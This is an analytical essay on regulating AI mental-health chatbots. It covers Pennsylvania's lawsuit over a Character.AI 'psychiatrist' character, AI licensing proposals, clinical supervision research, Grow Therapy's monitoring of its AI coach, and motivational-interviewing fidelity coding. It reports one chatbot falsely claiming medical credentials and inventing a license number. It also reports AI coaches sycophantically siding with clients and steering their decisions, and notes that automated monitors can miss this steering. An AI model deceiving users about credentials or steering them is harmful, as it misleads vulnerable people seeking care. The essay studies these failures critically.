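Character Technologies runs Character.AI, a service on which users talk to AI characters that they or other users created. On May 1, 2026, Pennsylvania sued the company on behalf of the state's medical board. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) describes how a state investigator in Harrisburg opened a free account and searched for "psychiatry."

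From the many characters in the search results, the investigator chose "Emilie," described as "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." By mid-April, users had interacted with this character about 45,500 times. The investigator typed that he had been feeling sad, empty, tired and unmotivated. The character brought up depression and asked whether he wanted to book an assessment. When he asked whether she could do the assessment herself to see if medication might help, the character replied that this was "within my remit as a Doctor."

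The character also told him that she had studied medicine at Imperial College London, had practiced for seven years and was registered in the United Kingdom. When he asked about Pennsylvania, the software replied that she was licensed there too, mentioned "a stint in Philadelphia" and gave a number for a medical license that does not exist.

Pennsylvania's case rests on its Medical Practice Act, which makes it unlawful to practice medicine, or attempt to offer to practice it, without a license. The state argues that the company broke this law by letting a character pose as a licensed doctor when talking to the public. It wants a court order to stop this, which the act allows without proof that anyone was injured.

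Engadget's *Pennsylvania is suing Character.AI over chatbots that pretend to be licensed doctors* reports that Character Technologies declined to discuss the litigation directly when asked for a response. A spokesperson said that the characters are fictional and that a disclaimer in every chat tells users to treat what the characters say as fiction. Mondaq's *Pennsylvania Sues Character.ai Over Chatbot That Posed As Licensed Psychiatrist* (2026) describes the company's legal argument that someone who knows a conversation is fictional can't reasonably claim to have relied on it.

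That defense would be stronger against an injured user than against the medical board, which doesn't have to show that anybody relied on Emilie. The disclaimers may still affect whether the character was posing as a doctor at all. An actor who plays a surgeon isn't practicing medicine, because the audience knows it is watching a play. But theatergoers don't usually describe their own symptoms to the actor, and an actor would probably step out of the role if someone seriously asked about his license.

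The state may have more trouble showing that the company, rather than the user who created Emilie, offered to practice medicine. The evidence is also a single conversation with one of more than 18 million characters, so it shows that the service could produce a false license number but not how often it does.

The case has moved slowly. Lopopolo reported in July that the company had until September 1 to respond, and *AI Chatbot's Medical Claims Highlight Enforcement Risks* (Nath, Quinn and Humphries, 2026) described the suit as still under way on August 18. A healthcare lawyer quoted in TechTarget's *Pennsylvania vs. Character.AI* said other states would have every reason to bring similar claims if Pennsylvania won.

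A win for the state would do more to stop AI characters from claiming false credentials than to limit their influence on users. If the character had been a "good listener" who asked the same questions about the investigator's mood but never mentioned medicine or a license, the state would have had much less to complain about, even though the effect on a depressed user might have been similar.

### Coaching and wellness products

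The main weakness of all three approaches is that the legality of a conversation can depend on how the company markets the service. For example, an AI coach gave a woman who had skipped three walks sympathy, praise and a smaller goal. A company would break Illinois law by selling this service as therapy for depression, but it could probably rely on the self-help exemption if it sold the same service, with identical wording, as a walking coach.

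Illinois law doesn't make it entirely clear whether the self-help exemption covers interactive AI coaches. The exemption is for "materials" and "resources," which sounds more like books and worksheets than interactive software, and a regulator might decide that a coach is neither. The definition of therapeutic communication mentions reassurance and goals, but it wouldn't settle the question because it appears in the rules for licensed professionals. A counselor in Chicago isn't allowed to let a chatbot reassure her clients between sessions, but a company with no counselors may be able to offer those clients the same chatbot as self-help.

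Colorado's statute has a similar but more explicit exception. National Law Review's *Colorado Joins Other State AI Leaders in Regulating the Use of AI* (2026) explains that the law exempts guided meditation, mood monitoring and other wellness tools that don't diagnose or treat mental disorders, provided that they clearly disclose that they are no substitute for clinical care. Some exception of this kind is reasonable, since few people want to ban meditation apps. But this one could also cover AI systems that do much of what a counselor does, because most of what a counselor says in an hour neither diagnoses nor openly treats anything, and a company can easily add the disclosure.

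Utah's test is harder to evade by changing a product's label, because it depends partly on what a reasonable user would believe. New York's S7263A, which the state senate passed in May 2026, would prevent chatbot operators from disclaiming liability under the bill by telling users that they are not talking to a human. Neither measure does much about an accurately labeled AI habit coach, because its users correctly believe that they are getting coaching, even though its replies still steer them.

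General-purpose assistants are another gap. In a March 2026 survey by the health research organization KFF, one in six American adults, and 28 percent of those under 30, had used an AI tool for mental health information or advice in the past year. KESQ's *States are rushing to regulate AI chatbots* (2026), which cites the survey, notes that people bring mental health problems to assistants that nobody designed or sold for that purpose. The point is fair, although the article draws on material from Wysa, which sells a mental health chatbot and would benefit from rules that covered its general-purpose competitors.

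### Arguments over the bans

Supporters of a ban care most about accountability. The psychologists' and family therapists' associations that sponsored SB 903 argued that AI tools lack a clinician's training, judgment and ethical accountability, and that a licensing board can discipline a clinician. Chatbots might also replace their members' work, which gives the associations another reason to support a ban but doesn't make their arguments wrong.

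One lawsuit that the California committee reviewed shows the kind of influence its members fear. The parents of a Texas boy with autism allege that he confided in a fictional psychologist on Character.AI about a family conflict. According to the court documents, the character replied, "It's like your entire childhood has been robbed from you," and asked whether he felt it was too late to get those experiences back. A human therapist who said this to an angry teenager would be taking a side and inviting him to take it too, and his parents could report her to a licensing board. But a ban on therapy services might not cover a character that a company offers as entertainment, so this example supports a title rule at least as well as it supports a ban.

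The strongest objection to a ban is that many people can't get the licensed care it tries to protect. Nearly a third of Californians live in areas with too few mental health providers, according to *California State Senate Approves Legislation to Protect Against Dangerous AI Therapy Products*, a press release from Senator Steve Padilla's office in favor of the ban. For someone on a six-month waiting list, the realistic alternative to a therapy chatbot may be a general-purpose assistant or no help at all.

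How much such a person loses depends on whether the banned chatbots work. The California committee cited a two-week trial of 70 college students in which, by its account, those who used Woebot, an early therapy chatbot, ended up with less depression and anxiety. The trial was small and short, and Woebot used scripted replies, so it is weak evidence about products built on language models. It also didn't measure whether the chatbot steered its users. The access argument has little force against title rules, since a company can follow them without withdrawing its product.

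Licensing law is also hard to enforce against AI systems. Users can create chatbot characters faster than any licensing department could review them, and a company can offer the same chatbot in every state from one office. The federal government has also discouraged state regulation. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a "minimally burdensome" national policy on AI. States can still act against companies that openly advertise AI therapy, but those companies can easily change their advertising in response.

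Companies also have a free-speech argument based on the Supreme Court's decision in *Chiles v. Salazar*, which held that calling a counselor's words a treatment did not turn them into conduct. A chatbot produces only words, so a company could argue that Illinois has restricted speech because of its therapeutic purpose. The state would reply that its law favors no viewpoint and concerns the qualifications of therapy providers, which Justice Gorsuch treated as the traditional role of licensing. *Chiles* involved a human speaker, and courts have not settled how far the First Amendment protects a language model's output or a user's interest in receiving it.

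Rules about who may use a professional title look safer from constitutional challenge, because the Constitution gives little protection to false or misleading commercial claims. A rule about what an AI coach may encourage would be more vulnerable. For example, a state that allowed AI coaches but forbade them to encourage divorce would be favoring one view, much as Colorado did in the law challenged in *Chiles*. After that decision, a state may find it easier to defend a ban on therapy by software than a rule about what the software may encourage.

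### Licensing the AI system

A state could instead let an AI system qualify as a practitioner. None of the laws in National Law Review's comparison does this, but some rules already treat approval by a public agency as a partial substitute for a licensed human. One draft of SB 903 would have let AI communicate therapeutically with clients if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, had approved it for that use. Colorado makes an exception for providers who use behavioral health technologies that the FDA has authorized. Authorization can be a serious obstacle, and problems with the FDA's marketing rules were part of why Woebot shut down its consumer app in 2025.

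A state that wanted to issue true licenses for AI systems would first have to decide what to test. The written examination is the easiest part of a counselor's license to copy but probably the least useful, since a language model may know the textbook answers and still steer its users. The supervised hours required of counselors are a better guide. Examiners could have the system talk to hundreds of simulated clients, and to volunteers with a clinician supervising, then study the transcripts.

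Examiners could also test whether an AI coach steers clients toward a particular decision. They could write two simulated clients who are identical except that one is leaning toward leaving her husband and the other toward staying, then run each conversation many times and measure whether the coach is warmer, or asks more skeptical questions, when the client leans one way. This would be nearly impossible with a human counselor, who would soon recognize the story. The test would measure steering directly, which no part of a counselor's license does. But simulated clients may not behave like real ones, a developer could tune its product to pass, and an hour-long test might miss influence that builds up over months. Examiners would have to keep the result separate from any measure of whether clients felt better.

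It is also unclear who should hold the license. The language model's developer controls its training but may know nothing about the instructions a coaching company adds. A clinician could take responsibility for the system under her own license, but she usually can't change the model or the instructions. The company that offers the AI coach to the public seems the best choice, because it writes the instructions, chooses the model and can switch the service off. It would need a contract requiring the developer to warn it before changing the model.

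Revoking an AI coach's license would be a much bigger step than disciplining one counselor, because every user would lose the coach on the same day, including people who depend on it. A board might hesitate to do that, so it would need lesser penalties, such as stopping new sign-ups or ordering the company to return to an earlier version.

Updates are the hardest problem in licensing AI coaches. A counselor keeps her license as she gains experience and changes gradually, but an AI coach can change abruptly when its company switches to a new model. If the license covered only the tested version, each update would require a new approval, which would delay safety fixes, but the original test would soon mean very little if the license covered all later versions.

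The board could require the company to repeat the paired-client test after every change to the coach, however small, and to report the results before releasing the new version to everyone. A compromise that required a new test only after major changes could miss important effects, because the size of a change is a poor guide to its effect. For example, one sentence added to the coach's instructions, telling it to keep users motivated to renew their subscriptions, could alter more conversations than a new model would. Most of the testing could be automatic, with examiners stepping in when the coach had begun to favor one side.

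## Clinical supervision and clinician review of AI coaches

Clinical supervision deals more directly with a counselor's sessions than the license examination or a board investigation does, and the supervisor can correct the counselor's work while the clients are still in treatment. People who worry about AI coaches often propose a similar arrangement, in which clinicians review what the software writes to clients.

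### The supervision hour

Every U.S. state requires counselors to practice under supervision before they can be fully licensed, according to Cook, Welfare and Jones (2020). The 107 counselors they surveyed, all working toward a full license, averaged about 65 minutes of supervision a week. For a counselor who sees twenty clients a week, that is about three minutes per client, so she has to choose which cases to discuss.

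A counselor might tell her supervisor about a man who is deciding whether to leave his father's building firm. She says he has become more assertive and has started to talk about working elsewhere. The supervisor might ask what he is afraid of, suggest an exercise or remind her to ask about his drinking. The supervisor hears a story about a man gaining confidence, but doesn't hear that the counselor asked three follow-up questions whenever he complained about his father and changed the subject when he spoke fondly of the work.

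If the supervisor suspected steering, she would be well placed to act. Supervisors are legally responsible for the service clients receive, as Cook and colleagues explain, and their evaluations affect whether the counselor gets her license. A supervisor can therefore ask for a recording, or tell the counselor to ask the man what he wants. Her independence varies, though. Employers had assigned supervisors to about half of the respondents, and an assigned supervisor may also be the counselor's manager. About a quarter paid an outside supervisor themselves, which gives the supervisor a reason not to be too demanding. A fully licensed counselor who only asks a colleague for advice can ignore it.

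A recording gives the supervisor much better evidence than the counselor's account. In *Assessing Cognitive behavioural Therapy in Irritable Bowel (ACTIB)*, the protocol for a trial of cognitive behavior therapy for irritable bowel syndrome, supervisors were to listen to and rate recordings from every therapist before a monthly 90-minute group meeting, where therapists could also raise difficult cases. A supervisor might notice the follow-up questions in the building firm session if she was listening for them and the counselor hadn't submitted her best session instead.

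According to *Contributory Factors to Self‐Disclosure in Clinical Supervision*, recordings are not always practical or routine, so supervisors depend mainly on what counselors tell them. Cook and colleagues cite an earlier study in which counselors working toward a license relied on their own accounts 80 percent of the time, and on recordings or live observation far less.

Listening to recordings also takes time away from discussion. *The effects of clinical supervision on supervisees and patient outcomes in psychotherapy* (Schreyer, Leithner and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which patients' symptoms fell about as much with supervision that included audio recordings as with no supervision. The trial's researchers suspected that playing the recordings had left too little time to talk about the cases.

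In live supervision, the supervisor watches the session as it happens. In the "bug-in-the-eye" version, she types comments on a screen only the therapist can see, while other versions use an earpiece. She can suggest a question, such as what the client likes about his firm, while the therapist can still ask it in that session, which no other form of supervision allows. Schreyer and colleagues report that earlier reviews found live supervision more effective than none and about as effective as other kinds. But it occupies a senior practitioner for the whole session and brings another person's preferences into the conversation.

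Counselors' own accounts of their sessions have some value. Marino, Porter and colleagues (2026), in *Therapist self-report reliability and accuracy in individual vs. conjoint systemic family therapy*, analyzed 165 sessions that 18 therapists at a New York clinic had recorded between 2007 and 2012. Right after each session, the therapist rated how extensively she had used seven family therapy techniques, and trained observers later rated the recording. The two sets of ratings agreed well, with a coefficient of 0.76 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. But therapists overestimated their use of the techniques in sessions with a single client, and agreement was poor (0.31) on whether they had explored deeper family themes such as trust and loyalty.

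These therapists had good conditions for accurate reporting. They had taken a three-hour course in the scoring, filled in the form immediately, and rated things they were trying to do. A counselor in ordinary supervision may describe a session from several days earlier.

### What counselors leave out

Counselors also withhold things from their supervisors on purpose. In an influential 1996 study, Ladany and colleagues asked trainees what they had withheld. The most common answer was negative reactions to the supervisor, followed by personal issues, clinical mistakes and worries about evaluation, according to Žvelc and Žvelc in *Supervisees’ experience of non-disclosure in psychotherapy supervision*. Ladany's team thought it reasonable for trainees to keep personal matters to themselves, since nobody can discuss everything. Žvelc and Žvelc object that some personal matters affect the therapy.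 For example, a counselor's recent divorce might explain why she brightens when a client criticizes his wife.

Cook and colleagues asked respondents about 30 things that a counselor might hold back. About 95 percent had withheld at least part of something, and 53 percent had withheld at least one thing completely. The 95 percent figure includes even slight withholding, because respondents rated each item from 1, "fully disclosed," to 7, "decided not to disclose," and the researchers counted every answer above 1. Only about one in ten of the people who received the survey returned it, so the respondents may not be typical.

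The thirteen items that counselors most often withheld in full all concerned the supervisor or the supervision, such as doubts about the supervisor's competence. Two-thirds of counselors had fully disclosed their clinical mistakes, and one had hidden them entirely. They were less open about feelings that might lead them to steer a client. Nearly half had at least partly withheld that they identified with a client, 40 percent had done so with a negative reaction to a client, and a third with a positive one.

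In addition, 69 percent had kept some or all of a disagreement with their supervisor to themselves. A supervisor can help a client only if the counselor does what they agreed. A counselor who thinks her supervisor is wrong about the building firm may say she agrees and then carry on as before. If the supervisor relies on her account, he may never find out.

A good relationship with the supervisor seems to reduce withholding. *Supervisee nondisclosures in clinical supervision* (2024), a meta-analysis of 61 articles covering 12,376 participants, found that withholding was more closely related to the quality of that relationship than to the supervisee's characteristics. These are correlations, so withholding may also damage the relationship. Trust can't correct selective attention that the counselor hasn't noticed, and the surveys can't measure it.

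### Does supervision work?

Schreyer and colleagues carried out what they believe is the first meta-analysis of supervision's overall effects on therapists and patients. They found 32 studies that took measurements before and after a period of supervision, and pooled results from 13 that had a comparison group. The therapists in the 32 studies ranged from trainees to fully trained practitioners.

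The results are in units of Hedges' g, which lets researchers combine studies that used different scales. Hedges' g is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores are spread. It includes a small correction because small samples tend to exaggerate effects. If scores on a test of counseling skill have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.47 means the supervised group scored 4.7 points higher on average.

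| Outcome | Comparisons | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapists' competence | 7 | 0.47 | −0.14 to 1.07 |
| Therapeutic alliance | 8 | 0.52 | −0.24 to 1.27 |
| Patients' symptoms | 9 | −0.24 | −0.48 to 0.00 |

A negative figure for symptoms means that patients had fewer of them, so all three averages favor supervision. But all three confidence intervals, which show the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data, include zero, so supervision might help a good deal or not at all.

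The results are weak partly because many studies compared one kind of supervision with another, such as live comments with comments on a video afterward. The effects were large in comparisons with unsupervised groups (g = 0.95 for competence and 1.12 for alliance) but close to zero in comparisons with other active forms of supervision. This pattern would make sense if supervision works and its format matters little, but the large effects come from only three comparisons for competence and four for alliance.

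Schreyer and colleagues rated the certainty of the evidence as very low for all three outcomes. Only three of the 32 studies had a low risk of bias. Differences in study design could also hide a real effect. One trial randomized which patients a therapist discussed in supervision, rather than which therapists received it, and found no advantage for the patients discussed. The therapists may have used what they learned with their other patients too. Kühne, Maas and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion in *Empirical research in clinical supervision* (2019). The most consistent finding in the 15 studies they reviewed was that therapists liked supervision and found it helpful.

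None of the three outcomes measures steering. A strong alliance is partly agreement about the work, and the therapist may have persuaded the client to agree. To test whether supervision limits steering, researchers could randomly assign counselors to supervision with or without recordings, then have raters who didn't know the assignment check which client statements the counselors responded to warmly.

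To reduce steering, supervisors must be able to change what counselors do in sessions, and there is some evidence that they can. In one uncontrolled study that Schreyer and colleagues describe, clinicians followed a treatment manual more closely when their supervisors combined support with direction than when they offered support alone. But clinicians who follow a manual more closely may not steer less, since the manual may itself favor a goal.

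A much-cited result seems to show that supervision makes almost no difference to clients. Rousmaniere and colleagues (2016) analyzed the outcomes of 6,521 clients whose 175 trainee therapists worked under 23 supervisors. *Outcomes Framework for Supervision*, an article from the American Association for Marriage and Family Therapy, reports that the supervisors accounted for less than 1 percent of the variation in clients' outcomes. Whipple, Hoyt and colleagues (2020) repeated the analysis with 3,030 clients, 80 therapists and 39 supervisors in *Supervisor Variance in Psychotherapy Outcome in Routine Practice* and got the same result.

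Both studies compared supervisors with one another. Every trainee had a supervisor, so the researchers couldn't see what would have happened without supervision. The variation between the 23 supervisors would have been zero whether they were all equally helpful or all useless. The result does suggest that a client gains little, at least in symptoms, from having a counselor with one supervisor rather than another.

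The AAMFT article concludes that supervisors should track clients' results directly, using a scorecard that one of its writers helped develop. Its example shows why this would not prevent therapists and supervisors from steering clients. A 16-year-old girl with anorexia calls social services and says her family is killing her. Her therapist and the supervisor consult the family and other professionals, then choose goals that include weight gain and more visits home without incident. They treat her growing willingness to go home as a sign of success. She may well have wanted to go home, but the scorecard would show the same result if they had talked her into it.

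### Clinician review at Grow Therapy

Supervisors can depend less on a counselor's account of sessions if software reviews the sessions first. *Pedagogical AI in Mental Health* (Sharma, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that would analyze recordings of human therapists and alert a supervisor to urgent cases within seconds instead of days. In a small test of 22 interviews, the system identified risk correctly only 64 percent of the time, and the interviewer was a virtual agent rather than a therapist.

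The complete text of an AI coach's conversations is available from the start. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) describes in unusual detail how Grow Therapy, an American firm that connects patients with more than 25,000 licensed clinicians, reviews this text. The firm offers its clients an AI coach to use between therapy sessions, and clients had 352,649 conversations with it over about ten months.

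Scult and colleagues reject "human-in-the-loop" review, in which a clinician checks everything the AI system writes. It would slow replies, and they argue that it might also be less safe. Research on vigilance has found that even motivated people struggle to watch for rare events for more than about half an hour. As the software improves, serious errors become rarer, and a clinician reading hundreds of acceptable conversations becomes more likely to miss a bad one. Scult and colleagues prefer "human-on-the-loop" oversight, in which people monitor overall quality, investigate flagged cases and improve the system.

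The vigilance argument is persuasive for rare emergencies but weaker for steering, because steering may not be rare. If a line in the coach's instructions steers every conversation, a clinician who knew what to look for could detect it by reviewing thirty conversations.

The company first limits what the coach may do. Psychologists wrote its instructions, drawing on several established therapies, including motivational interviewing. Under these instructions, the coach should support reflection and practice, but not diagnose, recommend medication, change a treatment plan or guide a client through trauma. If a client asks for any of these, the coach is supposed to send her back to her therapist.

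Before releasing a new version of the instructions, the company tests it on simulated clients. One, for example, asks for help with anxiety and gradually reveals that he is taking more of his medication than his doctor prescribed. A separate language model scores the conversations against criteria that the clinical team wrote, and the company checks a sample of these scores against human ratings. The company gives versions that pass to some real clients, while others keep the existing version. It then compares the two groups on quality, safety and client measures such as changes in mood and progress toward goals.

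That last comparison could make steering worse. If one version gently explores whether a client wants to confront her sister and another encourages her to do it, the second may produce more hopeful language and more apparent progress, so the company may keep it. Scult and colleagues report that clients expressed more motivation or readiness to act by the end of 64.9 percent of conversations. They present this as a measure of quality, though some of it may be compliance rather than progress. They also don't compare these clients with others who spent the same time writing in a diary.

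While a client is talking to the coach, a second language model checks her messages for signs of danger, such as suicidal thoughts or violence at home. If it detects a serious concern, the software pauses the conversation, shows crisis resources and notifies her therapist. This is the only part of the system that acts before the coach's next reply. Because it checks only the client's messages, it would not detect a coach persuading her to leave her marriage if she wrote nothing that suggested danger.

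The client's therapist can also read the conversations and switch the coach off, which gives her some of a supervisor's powers. But she may be the one steering the client. In one sample message, the coach mentions that the therapist has been working with the client on a letter to his daughter and asks whether he has tried it. The reminder is useful if he wants to write the letter, but if the letter was mainly the therapist's idea, the coach extends her influence from an hour a week to any time he opens the app.

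After each conversation, another automated evaluator scores it for qualities such as empathy, safety and effectiveness. Psychologists and clinical social workers then review a subset. They prioritize conversations in which the safety system intervened, and look more often at those with low scores or unusual length. They also read a random sample of unflagged conversations as a baseline. When they find a recurring problem, engineers can change the coach's instructions, the safety thresholds or the evaluator.

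### Siding with clients

The reviewers did find one form of steering. When clients described conflicts with other people, the coach tended to accept and reinforce their version instead of helping them consider their own part. The company traced some of this to the coach's memory. Over many messages, the coach accumulated the client's view of the situation and increasingly echoed the client's feelings about it.

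Scult and colleagues illustrate the problem with an invented conversation, which did not come from their coach. A client complains about a friend with bipolar disorder who snaps at people and blames mood swings. The coach calls this unhealthy, asks whether the client has thought about "distancing yourself" and then says that self-protection is "the right call." The client came in hurt and leaves having decided to end the friendship, and the coach never asks what the friend might say. The automated evaluator rated the conversation unacceptable for taking sides, giving directive advice and acting as a friend instead of a coach.

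The company shortened the stretch of earlier conversation that the model could draw on, so that it would drift less toward the client's view. A later evaluation found a measurable improvement, though Scult and colleagues do not say how large it was. However, a coach with less memory may forget things that the client wants it to know.

This is better evidence about steering than anything in the research on human supervision. People read conversations, noticed a slant, identified a likely cause and checked whether later conversations had changed.

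The reviewers found this slant partly because the company had a criterion for it. The evaluator scores conversations for sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and for encouraging dependence, and it can give a lower effectiveness score for directive advice. No criterion directly covers selective attention or the choice of goal.

Another invented conversation shows how much a coach can influence a user and still score "good" on every criterion. A student is anxious about her grades. The coach suggests that her worth feels completely tied to her performance, and that she explore this with her therapist. Both remarks are reasonable, but they give her an explanation of her problem and a reason to have more therapy. Grow Therapy connects people with therapists, so it benefits from that advice even when the advice is right.

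Clinicians may also miss skillful steering by an AI coach, because they mostly review conversations with low scores, unusual length or safety alerts. Such steering may produce a warm, efficient conversation that ends with a motivated client. That conversation is likely to score well, so clinicians would see it mainly through the random sample.

### What the company hasn't reported

Scult and colleagues report that clinicians confirmed flagged conversations as lower quality at about four times the rate of unflagged ones. The automated scores therefore help clinicians choose which conversations to review. But the paper doesn't give either rate, so readers can't tell how often the coach does badly. The rates could be 4 percent and 1 percent, or 80 percent and 20 percent.

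Readers also can't tell from the fourfold figure how many bad conversations the evaluator misses, because that depends on how many it flags. If it flags a fraction f of all conversations, and problems are four times as common in those as in the rest, then the flagged group contains 4f / (1 + 3f) of all the problems. That is about 17 percent of the problems if it flags 5 percent of conversations, and about 31 percent if it flags 10 percent. It would have to flag a fifth of all conversations to catch half of the bad ones. Scult and colleagues say that it captures "a substantial proportion" of quality concerns, but nobody outside the company can check this without knowing the share flagged.

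They also do not report how many conversations clinicians read, how often two clinicians agreed, or whether the clinicians knew which conversations the evaluator had flagged. A reviewer who expects a problem is more likely to find one, so clinicians who knew about the flags could have inflated the ratio.

Three of the five authors work for Grow Therapy, a fourth advises the company, and the fifth is collaborating with it on research. The company used an outside firm for security testing and has an external advisory committee, but the clinical findings come from people with a stake in the product. To their credit, they openly reported that the coach sided with clients. Still, complete transcripts solve the problem of nondisclosure only for people allowed to read them, and the company decides what to tell the public, much as a counselor in supervision decides what to tell her supervisor.

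### Reading every conversation

A randomized trial of Therabot, a generative AI therapy chatbot, published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, used closer oversight. Staff monitored participants' exchanges with the chatbot after the messages were sent, and contacted participants about safety concerns or inappropriate replies. A participant might therefore read a bad reply before staff could correct it, but staff did not have to rely on an automated score to find it.

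That kind of monitoring is easier in a trial, which has a limited number of participants and an end date. Because the trial tested the chatbot with people monitoring it, the results may not apply to the same chatbot without monitoring.

A company might still be able to afford to have people read every conversation afterward, though approving each reply in advance would make the coach too slow to use. Grow Therapy's coach had roughly 1,160 conversations a day. If each took five minutes to read, about a dozen people reading eight hours a day, seven days a week, could cover them all. Reviewers would still have trouble staying vigilant, and clients might not want strangers to read everything they write.

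To detect steering, a company could learn more by reading fewer conversations and comparing them. Reviewers could adapt the paired-client test proposed for licensing by collecting a hundred real conversations about the same kind of decision, such as leaving a job, and checking whether the coach tends to favor one choice. A slant that looks like ordinary encouragement in one conversation might be obvious across a hundred, though reviewers would need to make sure they didn't share it. With a client's permission, they could also read several months of her conversations to see whether her goals had changed and who first suggested the change.

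## Fidelity coding of recorded sessions

Of the six safeguards, fidelity coding addresses steering most directly, because the raters, called coders, hear what the counselor said to the client. An examiner tests what she knows, and a supervisor usually hears her account of the session.

How much coders can learn about steering depends on their manual. The manual for motivational interviewing (MI) is a useful case because MI is meant to replace arguing with clients. The counselor listens for change talk (a client's own statements in favor of changing) and sustain talk (their statements in favor of staying as they are).

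*From Persuasion to Partnership*, a review of motivational interviewing in veterinary practice, describes the MITI as the most widely used standard for scoring the method. The *Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity Coding Manual 4.2.1* (Moyers, Manuel and Ernst, 2015) gives the rules for its current version.

### How the MITI works

Before coding, the coder learns the session's change goal, such as drinking less, and writes it on the form. She then listens to a randomly selected 20-minute segment of the recording. When the manual's developers tried longer segments, coders had trouble staying attentive and forming an overall judgment.

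The coder gives the counselor four global ratings from 1 to 5, starting at 3 and moving up or down. Cultivating Change Talk measures how actively the counselor encourages the client's statements in favor of the change goal. Softening Sustain Talk measures how well she avoids dwelling on his reasons against it. Partnership measures how much she shares power and treats the client as the main expert on his own change. Empathy measures how well she understands, or at least tries to understand, his point of view. Coders are supposed to ignore warmth and sympathy when they rate empathy.

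The coder also counts specific behaviors. She divides the counselor's speech into utterances, each a complete thought, and gives each utterance at most one of ten codes. Each code counts only once per volley, which is an uninterrupted stretch of counselor speech, so four questions in a row count as one.

Four of the codes cover ordinary listening and encouragement. The Question code applies to any question the counselor asks. A Simple Reflection restates what the client said and adds little, while a Complex Reflection adds substantial meaning or emphasis. An Affirm is a genuine and specific remark about the client's strengths, efforts or worth, so "Way to go!" is too vague to count.

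### Informing, persuading and asking permission

The other six codes separate different ways of giving advice, disagreeing and leaving the choice to the client.

| Code | When coders use it |
|---|---|
| Giving Information | The counselor informs, educates or gives a professional opinion neutrally, without advising or warning |
| Persuade | She openly tries to change the client's opinions, attitudes or behavior, or gives advice or biased information without making clear that he is free to ignore it |
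| Persuade with Permission | She persuades after he asks for her opinion or she asks to give it, or her wording leaves him free to reject it |
| Confront | She directly disagrees, argues, corrects, criticizes, shames or warns, or questions his honesty |
| Seeking Collaboration | She explicitly tries to share power, for example by asking whether she may give advice or what he thinks of it |
| Emphasizing Autonomy | She clearly places the decision, and responsibility for it, with him |

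The code for a piece of advice depends on its wording. In the manual's examples, if a counselor says that cardiac rehabilitation is the best choice "for most people in your situation," the coder records Giving Information. If she says it is the best choice "for you," the coder records Persuade. If she then asks what the patient thinks of that option, the coder records Persuade with Permission and Seeking Collaboration.

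A heart patient would probably hear all three as recommendations. The first may be the most persuasive because it sounds like a plain fact. The coding rules also tend to undercount persuasion, because a coder who can't decide between Persuade and Giving Information must choose Giving Information. Moyers and colleagues chose this rule to set a high threshold for coding Persuade.

Once a client has agreed to hear suggestions on a subject, that permission may cover several minutes of advice, though it can lapse if the counselor changes the subject or starts prescribing a plan. If the counselor asks permission perfunctorily or doesn't wait for the answer, the coder can lower her Partnership rating but may still record Persuade with Permission.

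The rules are stricter about giving credit. "Would it be all right if we talked about smoking?" counts as Seeking Collaboration, but asking what the client already knows about smoking counts only as a Question. "No one can force you to stop drinking" counts as Emphasizing Autonomy. A coder who is unsure whether a statement is Seeking Collaboration or Emphasizing Autonomy records Seeking Collaboration, because Emphasizing Autonomy is harder to achieve and more important to the theory of motivational interviewing.

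Whether a coder applies the Confront code depends heavily on the counselor's tone. A counselor can confront a client with a question, such as whether he really has no concerns whatsoever about his drinking. If the coder can't tell whether a statement is a confrontation or a reflection, she records neither.

### Scores and thresholds

Coders combine the ratings and counts into six summary scores:

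- Technical = (Cultivating Change Talk + Softening Sustain Talk) / 2
- Relational = (Partnership + Empathy) / 2
- Percentage of complex reflections = Complex Reflections / (Simple Reflections + Complex Reflections)
- Reflection-to-question ratio = all reflections / Questions
- Total MI-adherent = Seeking Collaboration + Affirm + Emphasizing Autonomy
- Total MI non-adherent = Confront + Persuade

The manual suggests two levels of proficiency.

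| Score | Fair | Good |
|---|---|---|
| Relational | 3.5 | 4 |
| Technical | 3 | 4 |
| Complex reflections | 40% | 50% |
| Reflections to questions | 1:1 | 2:1 |
| Total MI-adherent | None set | None set |
| Total MI non-adherent | None set | None set |

These thresholds rest on expert opinion. Moyers and colleagues set none for the last two totals because they had no supporting data. The manual therefore has no limit on how often a counselor may persuade or confront a client. Coders would probably lower her Partnership rating if she did it often, but a Partnership rating of 2 and an Empathy rating of 5 average 3.5, which still meets the threshold for fair. Persuade with Permission doesn't count toward either total, so a counselor who has the client's permission can give a lot of advice without affecting them.

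### A worked example

The table shows eight volleys from an invented session with a man who drinks most evenings and is unsure whether to cut down. The change goal on the coder's form is "drinking less."

| | What the client has just told her | The counselor's words | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | His wife wants him to drink less | "She'd like you to cut down." | Simple Reflection |
| 2 | He isn't sure he drinks too much | "How much do you drink on a normal night?" | Question |
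| 3 | He has four or five beers, which relax him but leave him slow in the morning | "You like how they relax you, but you're starting to wonder if they're worth it." | Complex Reflection |
| 4 | He was late for work twice this month | "You'd feel much better if you stopped drinking on weeknights." | Persuade |
| 5 | He tried that in January and lasted a week | "Only a week? You can't have tried very hard." | Confront |
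| 6 | It was harder than he expected | "What did you notice during that week?" | Question |
| 7 | He slept better | "You got better sleep." | Simple Reflection |
| 8 | He still doesn't know what he wants to do | "It's up to you whether anything changes." | Emphasizing Autonomy |

There are three reflections and two questions, a ratio of 1.5. One of the three reflections (33 percent) is complex. The MI-adherent total is 1 and the non-adherent total is 2.

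Suppose the counselor had worded the fourth and fifth volleys differently. In the fourth she says, "I think stopping on weeknights would help you, but it may not suit you. What do you think of it as an option?" If the question sounds genuine, the coder records Persuade with Permission and Seeking Collaboration. In the fifth she says, "You'd hoped to keep it up, and it still bothers you that you didn't." The coder records a Complex Reflection because the client hasn't mentioned hope or regret.

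| Score | Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Reflections to questions | 3 / 2 = 1.5 | 4 / 2 = 2 |
| Complex reflections | 1 / 3 = 33% | 2 / 4 = 50% |
| Total MI-adherent | 1 | 2 |
| Total MI non-adherent | 2 | 0 |

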